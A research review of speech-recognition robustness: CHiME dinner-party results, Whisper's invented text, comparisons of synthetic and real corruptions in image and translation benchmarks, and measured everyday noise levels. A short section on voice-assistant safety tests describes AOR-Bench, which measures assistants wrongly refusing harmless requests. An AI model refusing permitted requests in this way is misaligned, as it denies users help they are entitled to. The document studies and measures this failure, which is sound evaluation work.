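*The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes CHiME-5, a set of recordings of 20 dinner parties in real homes. At each party, four friends cooked, ate and then moved to the living room, talking about whatever they liked for at least two hours. Six devices with four microphones each were placed around the home, and each person also wore a pair of microphones. The organisers arranged the parties, so the recordings are not quite everyday life, but nobody scripted the conversation or chose the noise.

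Although systems received the start and end time of each utterance and the name of its speaker, the best of the three baseline recognisers had a word error rate (WER) of 81.3% on the distant microphones. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) reused the recordings and added a harder task, in which systems also had to work out who was speaking and when. The score for this task, speaker-attributed WER, compares what each person said with what the system attributes to that person. A correct word under the wrong name counts as both a deletion and an insertion, so a system that recognises 100 words perfectly but misattributes ten of them has a speaker-attributed WER of 20%.

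*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) reports that the CHiME-6 baseline had an error rate of about 78% on this measure. By CHiME-8, in 2024, the best systems had reduced the error rate on these dinner party recordings to just over 30%, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025).

The three figures are not directly comparable. The 81.3% comes from the development set, where more than one person is talking in about 40% of the audio, compared with 25% in the evaluation set (*Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend*, 2019). The scoring rules also changed, and the last figure is for the best systems rather than a baseline. Progress has still been large, but nearly a third of the words remained wrong or misattributed, even though almost every team combined several recognisers.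 *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) compares newer systems but leaves out the CHiME-6 parties, describing the recordings as too difficult for single-microphone systems and too long for most systems built on language models.

### What distance, noise and overlap each contribute

The worn and distant microphones in CHiME-5 recorded the same words at the same time, so comparing them gives an idea of the effect of distance. The best baseline had a WER of 47.9% on the worn microphones, 33 points lower than on the distant ones. Some of this gap is due to noise, because the voice is weaker at a distant microphone relative to both the echo and the background noise.

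The differences between rooms were much smaller. At the two parties in the development set, the WER was 87.3% and 81.6% in the kitchen, and between 77.6% and 80.6% in the other rooms. The kitchen added 1 to 8 points, and Barker and colleagues suspect that people moving around, along with the noise, contributed to this.

Tawara and colleagues measured the effect of overlapping speech by scoring segments with and without overlap separately. They used office meetings from the NOTSOFAR-1 dataset and dinner parties from DiPCo, which has background music and a larger, more reverberant room. The table gives speaker-attributed error rates with one distant microphone for two systems. DiCoW extends Whisper to transcribe one chosen speaker at a time, and VibeVoice uses a language model to transcribe whole conversations.

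| Recordings and system | Segments with overlap | Segments with one speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Office meetings, DiCoW | 29.0% | 7.8% |
| Office meetings, VibeVoice | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Dinner parties, DiCoW | 37.7% | 34.6% |
| Dinner parties, VibeVoice | 78.4% | 51.5% |

Tawara and colleagues conclude that overlap is the main obstacle. The error rates support this for the office meetings, where DiCoW made nearly four times as many errors per word when people overlapped. The paper bases its conclusion on the share of errors in segments with overlap, about 90% in the office meetings. This is weaker evidence, because those segments also contain 75% of the words and would hold most of the errors even if overlap did no harm.

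At the dinner parties, DiCoW did almost as badly when only one person was talking as when people talked over each other. Reducing its error rate in the overlapping segments to the rate in the others would have lowered its overall rate only from 36.8% to about 34.6%. Echo, music and distance probably matter more there, although DiCoW may also have been better prepared for the offices. Vispute and colleagues note that a close relative of DiCoW was trained partly on NOTSOFAR-1.

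These causes also interact. In *LOTUSDIS* (2025), a collection of Thai meetings recorded at several distances, overlapping speech raised the WER on every microphone, but most on the distant ones. Testing distance and overlap separately and adding the losses would therefore underestimate the errors when both occur.

A system that handles noise well may still perform poorly when the microphone is far away. When Mansoor and colleagues tested dictation systems on speech replayed in a room, WERs with babble ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. Zoom Scribe had the lowest WER with babble and with a television playing, but it was worse than average when the microphone was far away and the room was quiet.

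### Losing track of who said what

A benchmark that uses one speaker per clip cannot detect words attributed to the wrong person. In a meeting, that mistake can attribute one person's promise to someone else. Vispute and colleagues tested whether transcription services keep the same label for the same person across 129 office meetings. Requiring consistent labels changed the ranking of the commercial services. The best system had an average error rate of 47.1%, against 54.8% for the next, over the original meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and two CHiME-6 parties. The best system was the researchers' own product, so an independent test would be useful.

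Systems can also recognise words correctly but assign them the wrong times. In the office meetings, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a speaker-attributed error rate of 39.1%, not far behind VibeVoice at 35.8%. When Tawara and colleagues accepted only words placed within five seconds of the right time, VibeVoice's rate rose to 36.6% and Gemini's to 126.3%. A reader might find Gemini's transcript usable, but a program that used it to jump to a particular moment would often land in the wrong place. Voxtral, another transcription system, reported more than 50 speakers in some of the dinner parties, which each had four.

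Long recordings can cause failures even without noise. *MOSS Transcribe Diarize Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4o could not accept some long recordings in full, and Gemini 3 Pro often failed to return a transcript in the required format. The developers of a competing system wrote the report, but others can easily check at least the length limit.

For *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded up to eight people around a table holding up to four separate conversations. A camera in the middle captured all their faces, and systems had to transcribe each person. Recognisers that used only sound had word error rates (WERs) above 100%. The best baseline, which also used video and had been trained on similar recordings, still had a WER of 49.9%, mostly because it inserted extra words. According to *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec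 Challenge* (2026), the best audio-visual recognisers reach WERs as low as 0.9% to 1.5% on standard collections of talks and television, but often fail in natural conversation.

Real conversations are also hard for methods that separate overlapping voices. Neural networks usually learn this from artificial mixtures, because training requires a clean copy of each voice. Cornell and colleagues found that every team in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 instead relied on guided source separation. This older method fits a statistical model to the recording itself, using several microphones and an estimate of who is speaking when. One team tried a neural separator and found that it confused speakers when they took turns quickly in noise.

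How much these errors matter depends on what people do with the transcript. Cornell and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise office meetings from each competing system's transcripts, and GPT-4o grade the summaries. Systems with error rates above 50% received roughly the same grades as the best system, which had an error rate of about 11%. The grades fell clearly only when the researchers deleted half the words at random, not when they shuffled the speaker labels. This suggests that language models can summarise a poor transcript well, but also that the grades are insensitive to who said what, which meeting notes are often meant to record.

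*CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with automatic scores in a CHiME-9 task on making conversation easier to follow for people with hearing loss. The best systems made noisy four-person conversations substantially more intelligible than the baseline did, but the automatic scores did not reflect how well listeners understood the conversations.

### Text that nobody spoke

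Speech recognisers sometimes write fluent sentences that have no basis in the audio. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to this problem, using interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short segments through Whisper twice and checked by hand those where the two transcripts differed by several words.

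Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4% of those they tested. The true rate was probably higher, because their method compared two runs and missed any invention that was identical in both. They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or imitated an authority such as a news presenter. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

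OpenAI later updated Whisper, and by December 2023 it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Services from five competing companies invented none for the same segments. But the researchers had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show whether the other services invented text for other audio.

Pauses seem to be one reason Whisper invents text. In recorded interviews, people with aphasia were silent for 41% of the recording on average, compared with 15% for people without it, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their segments, compared with 1.2%. Within each group, however, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than those without, so these interviews alone are weak evidence that pauses are a cause.

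Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, provide stronger evidence from an experiment. They took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds, such as animals and machines, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 9 dB. The sounds played under the speech, before or after it, or both. The table shows how often Whisper then produced a known invented phrase or a repetition loop:

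| Length of added sound before or after speech | No noise under the speech | Noise under the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Long stretches without speech caused nearly all of the text that Whisper invented, while noise under the speech had almost no effect. Most added-noise benchmarks don't include such stretches, because they trim the noise to the length of the sentence. Complete silence had a similar effect to non-speech sounds, so the length of the gap mattered more than what filled it. Whisper may invent text less often in ordinary use, because Barański and colleagues fixed a setting that it normally changes when a transcript looks suspicious.

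Louder noise may cause Whisper to invent more text. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which this happened at SNRs of −2 and −4 dB.

The choice of fix also depends on the cause. Before transcription, Barański and colleagues ran SileroVAD, a program that detects speech and cuts out everything else. On speech with gaps but no overlapping noise, this lowered Whisper's WER from 104.8% to 8.0%. A denoising program did not help with the invented text. A developer who tested both programs on trimmed sentences could not have discovered the benefit of cutting out the gaps.

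Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 clips that contained no speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on a different set of clips. Adjusting the model's internal representations reduced that rate to 27.3%. The rate depends so much on the clips and settings that a single figure for how often Whisper hallucinates has little meaning.

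Newer recognisers produce text from noise too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, on a test set they assembled themselves. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that the fault can spread, because developers train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. Its test clips include room tone, the faint sound of a room where nobody is talking, which a device left on would record for much of the day.

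### Why an average error rate can hide inventions

If nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty and WER is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore measures the share of silent or noisy clips for which the recogniser outputs any text. A benchmark that scores only speech misses these failures.

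Even when people speak, rare invented words barely change the average WER. The segments in the aphasia study had about 14 words each. If a recogniser adds 15 invented words to each of 14 segments in every 1,000, it adds 210 words to about 14,000 spoken ones, which raises the WER by 1.5 percentage points. Writing "a" instead of "the" 210 times would raise it by the same amount.

Atwany and colleagues measured inventions separately from WER. They ran 1,000 examples from each of several collections through 20 recognisers and asked GPT-4o mini to decide whether each transcript contained invented text. The results for Whisper large-v3 include these:

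| Recordings | WER | Transcripts with inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Audiobooks, noisy version | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Office meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Supreme court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |

WER was almost the same on the medical and court recordings, but Whisper invented text more than three times as often on the court ones. Results on the noisy audiobooks did not predict either rate. A recogniser with a lower WER can also invent text more often. On a collection of conversational speech, Whisper had a WER of 15.5% and invented text in 7.9% of transcripts, while HuBERT, an older recogniser, had a WER of 21.3% and invented text in 2.4%.

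The labels are uncertain. On a sample of very poor transcripts, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, and two human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time. It is often hard to tell whether a recogniser misheard a phrase badly or made it up. The court recordings also differ from the medical ones in speakers, vocabulary and microphones, so the comparison doesn't show why the rate was higher. If the official text was misaligned with the audio or left out words, correct transcripts would have looked like inventions.

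### What live recordings leave out

The reference transcripts used for scoring contain gaps. Annotators of the CHiME-5 party recordings marked some passages as inaudible even though they listened to the worn microphones. CHiME-6 scoring drops these marks, so the reference has no words for some of the hardest speech. Error rates also depend on the rules for comparing text. When Tawara and colleagues switched from a scoring scheme that ignores hesitations such as "um" to a more literal one, the error rates of the leading CHiME-8 systems changed by 17% to 56% of their original value. Atwany and colleagues found that writing "23" instead of "two three" greatly inflated the WER on simulated air traffic control speech.

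Copyright and privacy also limit which sounds these recordings contain. The CHiME-5 organisers banned television and commercial music, two of the most common noises in a home, and silenced some passages that contained personal information. Medical recordings raise greater privacy problems. Mock consultations avoid them, but people playing patients are less likely to be in pain, short of breath or looking after a crying child.

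Vispute and colleagues fill some of these gaps by adding noise to recordings of real meetings. The added noise is 70% steady background noise, 15% muffled babble and 15% short sounds such as typing and doors, at an average SNR of 10 dB. This method keeps the natural overlaps and interruptions, and because the words stay the same, any change in the score must come from the noise. But because the noise is added after recording, the speakers don't raise their voices or otherwise adjust their speech in response to it (the Lombard effect).

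Published results may also be more favourable than a typical user's experience. Companies choose which tests of their own products to release. In CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, teams knew in advance which kinds of recording the organisers would use, and Cornell and colleagues recommend that future challenges keep some kinds secret. One CHiME-7 system performed best on the CHiME-6 party recordings but overestimated the number of speakers in two-person interviews, because its developers had tuned it too closely to the parties.

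### Background sound in safety tests of voice assistants

A voice assistant can refuse a harmless request or miss a dangerous one because of background sound. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests for wrongful refusals by combining speech that sounds harmful with background audio that makes it innocent. For example, a question about how to kill everyone in a building could be harmless over the sounds of a video game. The researchers pair the speech and background themselves instead of using recordings of people talking in real places.

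An assistant could fail such a test because it doesn't detect the background sounds, or because it detects them but responds too cautiously. The first explanation is plausible, since the models that Iyer and colleagues tested often described the speech in a recording and left out the other sounds. Asking the assistant to identify the background sounds before it answers would help show which explanation is correct.

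*VoiceAgentBench* (2025), which tests assistants that carry out tasks, runs its safety test with and without a written instruction to refuse malicious requests. Comparing the results shows how much the instruction helps. To measure the effect of a noisy room, a researcher would have to keep the instruction fixed and record the same requests in a quiet room and in a noisy one, such as a busy kitchen.

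The researcher should also count wrong refusals and missed warnings directly, because WER is a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. Tawara and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that transcribes "it is lovely" as "it is not", for a WER of 33%. Adding "yeah yeah yeah" to a correct six-word sentence gives a WER of 50% but changes nothing important. If someone tells an assistant "I have not taken my tablets" and the recogniser misses "not" because a pan clatters, the WER is only 17%, but the assistant may fail to remind them to take their medicine.

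## Evidence from image and text benchmarks

The largest audio comparisons of synthetic and natural conditions cover about two dozen systems, too few to settle whether synthetic damage predicts natural failures in general. Image researchers have made a similar comparison with more than 200 models, and translation researchers have tested whether training on artificial errors helps with real ones. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used models that are now obsolete, so their scores don't describe current systems. The disagreements over how to interpret those scores still matter for noise benchmarks.

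### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of computer-generated damage to ImageNet's test photographs. These include Gaussian noise, four kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph.

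To score a model on one type of damage *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older classifier:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

This stops the harder types of damage from dominating the average. On this measure, the classifier ResNet-50 averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's errors, but it also made far fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that the damage caused, robustness seemed to have declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

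### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem on a much larger scale, testing 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included the ImageNet-C corruptions. The natural ones used unaltered pictures, such as video frames, objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and ImageNetV2, a new test set that three of the same researchers had helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

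More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test set. Taori and colleagues therefore took 78 ordinary models, with no special training for robustness, and fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

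For example, a Google model called NoisyStudent classified 88.3% of the standard ImageNet photographs correctly. Based on the results of ordinary models, a classifier this accurate should score 79.7% on ImageNetV2. NoisyStudent scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. This was one of the better results, and it came from training on 300 million extra images rather than on synthetically corrupted ones.

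Models' effective robustness to synthetic image corruptions correlated weakly with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.24, and hardly at all with that on ObjectNet, at about zero. The correlation was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. For Gaussian noise alone, it was 0.08 on ImageNetV2 and 0.00 on ObjectNet. Brightness changes had a higher correlation on ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but training a model on them did not improve its effective robustness there, so a perturbation that is useful for testing robustness will not necessarily improve it when used in training.

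Removing the effect of overall accuracy can change the conclusion. Taori and colleagues report that an earlier study found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes and robustness to changes between video frames, while they found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They suggest that the earlier study's robustness measure reflected general accuracy, although that study also prepared its videos less carefully. The audio results in *TELEVAL* changed in the same direction, but less sharply, when the ranking used points lost to noise instead of final scores.

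### A test with real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of this work. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr and compared them with the computed blur in ImageNet-C, using ResNet-50 and nine alternatives. Some of the alternatives were larger or had more training data. Others had trained on altered pictures, using methods such as AugMix, which combines simple edits, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through a deliberately disturbed neural network. These are the error rates of six of the ten models:

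| Model | Undamaged photographs | Computed blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

The published figures give a correlation of 0.94 between the ten models' rankings on computed blur and on real blur, so computed blur was a very good guide to which of these models would cope best with real blur. General accuracy can't explain the agreement, because the models' ranking on undamaged photographs has a correlation of only 0.47 with their ranking on real blur.

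Results on synthetic blur were a poor guide to how much a method would help on real blur. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced error by 20 percentage points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. Training on altered images with AugMix beat using a larger model, ResNet-152, by 4 points on synthetic blur, but the two were level on real blur.

### How both results can hold

Taori and colleagues later added the models trained with AugMix and DeepAugment to their comparison. The ResNet-50 version had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of objects. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points, meaning it was no more robust than expected on that test set.

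The difference probably comes from what changes between the training and test pictures. AugMix and DeepAugment alter texture and fine detail, so they help when the test pictures differ in the same way, as blurred photographs and paintings do. ImageNetV2 consists mostly of new, ordinary photographs without such changes. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar limit in their own tests, where a ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 56.7% of French ones. With the four kinds of altered training pictures they tried, the error stayed between 55.4% and 59.3%.

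The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how far to generalise from the evidence. Taori and colleagues showed that an average over many corruptions does not measure robustness in general, but they explicitly allowed that particular corruptions might predict particular natural changes, as blur turned out to do. Hendrycks and colleagues called their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That claim is too strong, because blur was the only ImageNet-C corruption they compared directly with its natural counterpart.

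### Newer tests with real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how synthetic corruptions and real conditions affect models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were all trained on the same collection of street scenes. The researchers tested them on ImageNet-C's 15 types of damage and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

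| Computed damage | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Computed snow predicted results in real snow well, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the two look different to a person. Computed fog predicted results in real fog only weakly, and computed frost predicted them better. A corruption's name and appearance are therefore unreliable guides to what it predicts. Similarly, results on a mixture called "Classroom" may not predict results in real classrooms well.

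Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions, but their own results for fog and night are a good reason to keep doing so. They also correlated raw scores without controlling for accuracy in clear weather, so part of the 0.76 may reflect that some models are better in all conditions.

Recent benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still rely on computed damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the ImageNet-C approach to more kinds of damage and to questions that require reasoning. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 types of damage. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy but made the probabilities a model gave its options less trustworthy. Damage can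 turn a wrong answer into a right one merely by making the model's predictions less stable. These results reveal types of failure that accuracy scores don't capture, but without matching natural images they can't show how often those failures occur in use.

### Do rankings survive a new dataset?

Many of the image results suggest that models can score much lower on a new dataset while their ranking stays stable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced ImageNetV2, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place on one version of the new test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a more demanding test by Salaudeen and Hardt, who retrained six well-known learning algorithms on an alternative dataset called ImageNot. The algorithms brought gains similar to those on ImageNet.

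Salaudeen and Hardt's result concerns algorithms trained on the new data before the test. Someone who buys a speech recogniser usually gets a finished model, whose training data may include thousands of hours recorded in cafés and none in playgrounds. That model may lose its lead in places missing from its training data, even though its algorithm might keep the lead if retrained on recordings from those places.

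*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) is closer to a test with interfering sounds because it varies the background and keeps the classifiers the same. On a new set of images, accuracy with the hardest background pairing correlated at 0.93 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.87 across all the combinations tested. Some pairs of classifiers reversed order, but no reversal was large and certain enough to meet the study's criterion.

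A stable ranking may reflect differences in the models' general ability, which makes it weaker evidence for a benchmark than it appears. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted missing benchmark scores from the available ones. When two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, the predictions put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. A noise test that ranks such pairs in the same order as tests on real recordings may therefore add no information beyond other benchmarks. Close competitors are harder to rank, and SCENEBench's ranking check, borrowed from image research, was also inconclusive for them.

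### Scrambled letters and real misspellings

In a classic experiment on text, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated French, German and Czech talks into English. For artificial errors, they scrambled the letters of each word or replaced one letter with that of a neighbouring key. For natural errors, they collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and substituted them for the correct words wherever they could. Because a program inserted these real errors, the "natural" text is more like speech mixed with separately recorded background sound than speech recorded live in a noisy place.

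The table gives BLEU scores for one German system. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

| Text used for training | Clean test | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled letters | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural misspellings | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
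| All three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on scrambled letters almost completely solved that problem, with a gain of more than 32 points, but the gain on natural misspellings was only half a point. Testing only on scrambled text would have hidden this difference. Training on natural misspellings didn't help with scrambled letters and made results on clean text worse. Only training on the mixture worked for every kind of text.

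Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the natural errors to find out why. About a third were words spelled as they sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were words with missing letters. None of their artificial errors imitated either kind.

Results on artificial errors also did not reliably predict how systems would rank on natural ones. Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems on German and Czech. In German, the systems ranked in the same order on keyboard typos and natural misspellings. In Czech, the order was exactly reversed, although the three systems scored less than 2 points apart on natural misspellings.

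Later work found that training on artificial errors can help models handle real ones if the artificial errors are varied enough or resemble the real ones. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on a mixture of four kinds of artificial error recovered 20% to 50% of the quality lost to natural misspellings, but made no significant difference on text from Reddit. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead imitated the slang and typos of social media, and recovered part of the quality lost on real posts.

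Larger models have since made the original failures much rarer. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested four systems that translated clean English into French almost equally well, scoring 87.7 to 88.8 on COMET, an automatic quality scale. They then swapped two letters in a growing share of the words and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word had an error. Despite the similar clean scores, the estimated loss was 71 points for a small conventional system and 4 for GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Models that handled the artificial errors better also did better on real social media posts, so the crude test was useful here.

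Correcting spelling before translation helped with artificial errors but was less effective on social media posts, probably because they contained too few errors for the corrections to outweigh the corrector's own mistakes. Speech enhancement has the same weakness when the speech recogniser already handles noise well.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested language models using more than 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia edits, while *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typos from keyboard layouts and typing habits. Both found that larger models are not necessarily more robust. But they used different models and tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence on whether simulated typos can replace real ones. Running the same models on both sets of typos would test that directly.

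### What carries over to sound

The need to separate robustness from general accuracy applies equally to sound, as does the warning that fixes for synthetic damage may help less with real damage. The benefits of such fixes were smaller for real blur than for computed blur, and they almost vanished when the test changed from scrambled letters to real misspellings. But the correlations don't transfer to audio. The 0.24 correlation for ImageNetV2 comes from comparing damaged pictures with undamaged pictures of new objects. The nearest equivalent in audio would be testing whether errors in white noise predict errors on new talkers and topics in a quiet room, and few designers would expect them to.

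Sound also has a physical advantage. When speech and noise reach a microphone together, their pressures add, so a program that adds two recordings does the same thing as the air. Light from a scene rarely combines so simply, because an object in front hides whatever is behind it. Fog both dims an object and covers it with a grey glow, by amounts that depend on distance:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

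Here *J* is the light from the object, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance and β is the fog's density. If half the light from an object 50 metres away gets through the fog, 87% gets through from 10 metres and 25% from 100 metres. ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloud pattern over a flat picture, with no information about distance. This may be one reason it predicted results on real fog so poorly. Scrambling a word is even less like a natural process, since few people type that way.

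Speech mixed with a café recording can therefore be more realistic than most computed corruptions of images or text. The most similar image corruption is blur, in which a lens or a moving camera spreads each point of light over neighbouring points. A program can imitate blur well with convolution, the same operation that adds a room's echoes to speech. Convolution with measured echoes also gave realistic results in the DIRHA apartment.

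The advantage applies only to the mixing step. A correctly added mixture can still have the wrong sounds, levels or echoes, and *Speech Robust Bench* found far larger losses at real dinner parties than in added noise. Noise also changes how people talk (the Lombard effect), whereas fog mostly doesn't change the objects in a street scene. The clean speech recording may therefore be wrong before any noise is added.

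## Choosing interfering sounds and their levels

Software can add speech and noise much as they combine in air, but the designer still has to choose which sounds to add and how loud to make them. It is easy to set a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of −6 dB in a script without knowing how often users meet such noise. Hearing researchers have measured everyday SNRs, mostly to help design and test hearing aids, and their results are the best available guide.

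### Speech and noise levels in daily life

For *Speech Levels in Various Noise Environments* (1977), Pearsons, Bennett and Fidell recorded conversations in homes, hospitals, department stores, trains and aircraft, with a microphone at the listener's ear. Where the background was below 48 dB, people spoke at about 55 dB, measured one metre from the mouth. In louder places they raised their voices by only 0.6 dB per extra decibel of noise, so the SNR fell. They also moved closer together, from about 1 metre apart in quiet homes to 0.4 metres where the noise was above 70 dB, which alone makes the voice about 8 dB stronger at the ear. In 70 dB of noise, speech and noise were about equally loud at the listener's ear.

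By contrast, teachers in high-school classrooms with background noise of 45 to 55 dB spoke at 67 to 78 dB, raising their voices by 1 dB for each additional decibel of noise. The SNR one metre from a teacher therefore stayed near 22 dB. These figures come from lectures, so they can't be used to estimate levels for a pupil calling out a command from the back of the room.

Smeds, Wolters and Rung (2015), in *Estimation of Signal-to-Noise Ratios in Realistic Sound Scenarios*, used recordings that 20 hearing-aid users made over three or four days of ordinary life. A live recording contains only the sum of speech and noise. The researchers therefore measured the power of a stretch with speech and of a matching stretch without it, and subtracted:

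$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{speech and noise}} - P_{\text{noise}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

Very few situations had an SNR near or below 0 dB, and the average in babble was about 5 dB. The SNR estimates are least reliable in loud noise. If the noise is 0.5 dB quieter in the stretch without speech than during speech, a true SNR of 10 dB is estimated as 10.5 dB, but a true SNR of −10 dB is estimated as −6.3 dB.

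A fuller distribution comes from 20 adults aged 65 to 80 in Iowa and Illinois, who had mild to moderate hearing loss. They wore recorders on their chests for about ten hours a day over five to six weeks, and a phone prompted them roughly every two hours to describe what they were listening to. Across 894 situations with live speech, the median SNR was close to 10 dB at home and outdoors, and between 5 and 6 dB in traffic and indoor crowds. The SNR was between 2 and 14 dB in 63% of the situations and below 0 dB in 7.5%. Pearsons and colleagues found SNRs below 0 dB in about 15% of their measurements, probably because they sought out trains and aircraft. The share of very noisy situations therefore depends partly on how researchers choose when to measure.

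Weisser and Buchholz (2019), in *Conversational speech levels and signal-to-noise ratios in realistic acoustic conditions*, got cleaner measurements by moving the conversations into a laboratory. Pairs of people played a game that required them to talk while open headphones played recordings of everyday scenes at their original volume. The noise never reached the headset microphones at full strength, so it did not need to be subtracted. The average SNR could be negative when the noise exceeded about 69 dB with the partners one metre apart, or 75 dB at half a metre.

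In *The Ambisonics Recordings of Typical Environments (ARTE) Database*, Weisser and Buchholz list measured levels for 12 scenes recorded in Sydney, from 53 dB in a library to 80 dB in a food court. Seven are above 69 dB, the quietest being a moderately busy café at 71 dB, but only a train station and two food courts are above 75 dB. Two people talking in the café can probably keep the SNR positive by leaning in, but they often can't in the food courts.

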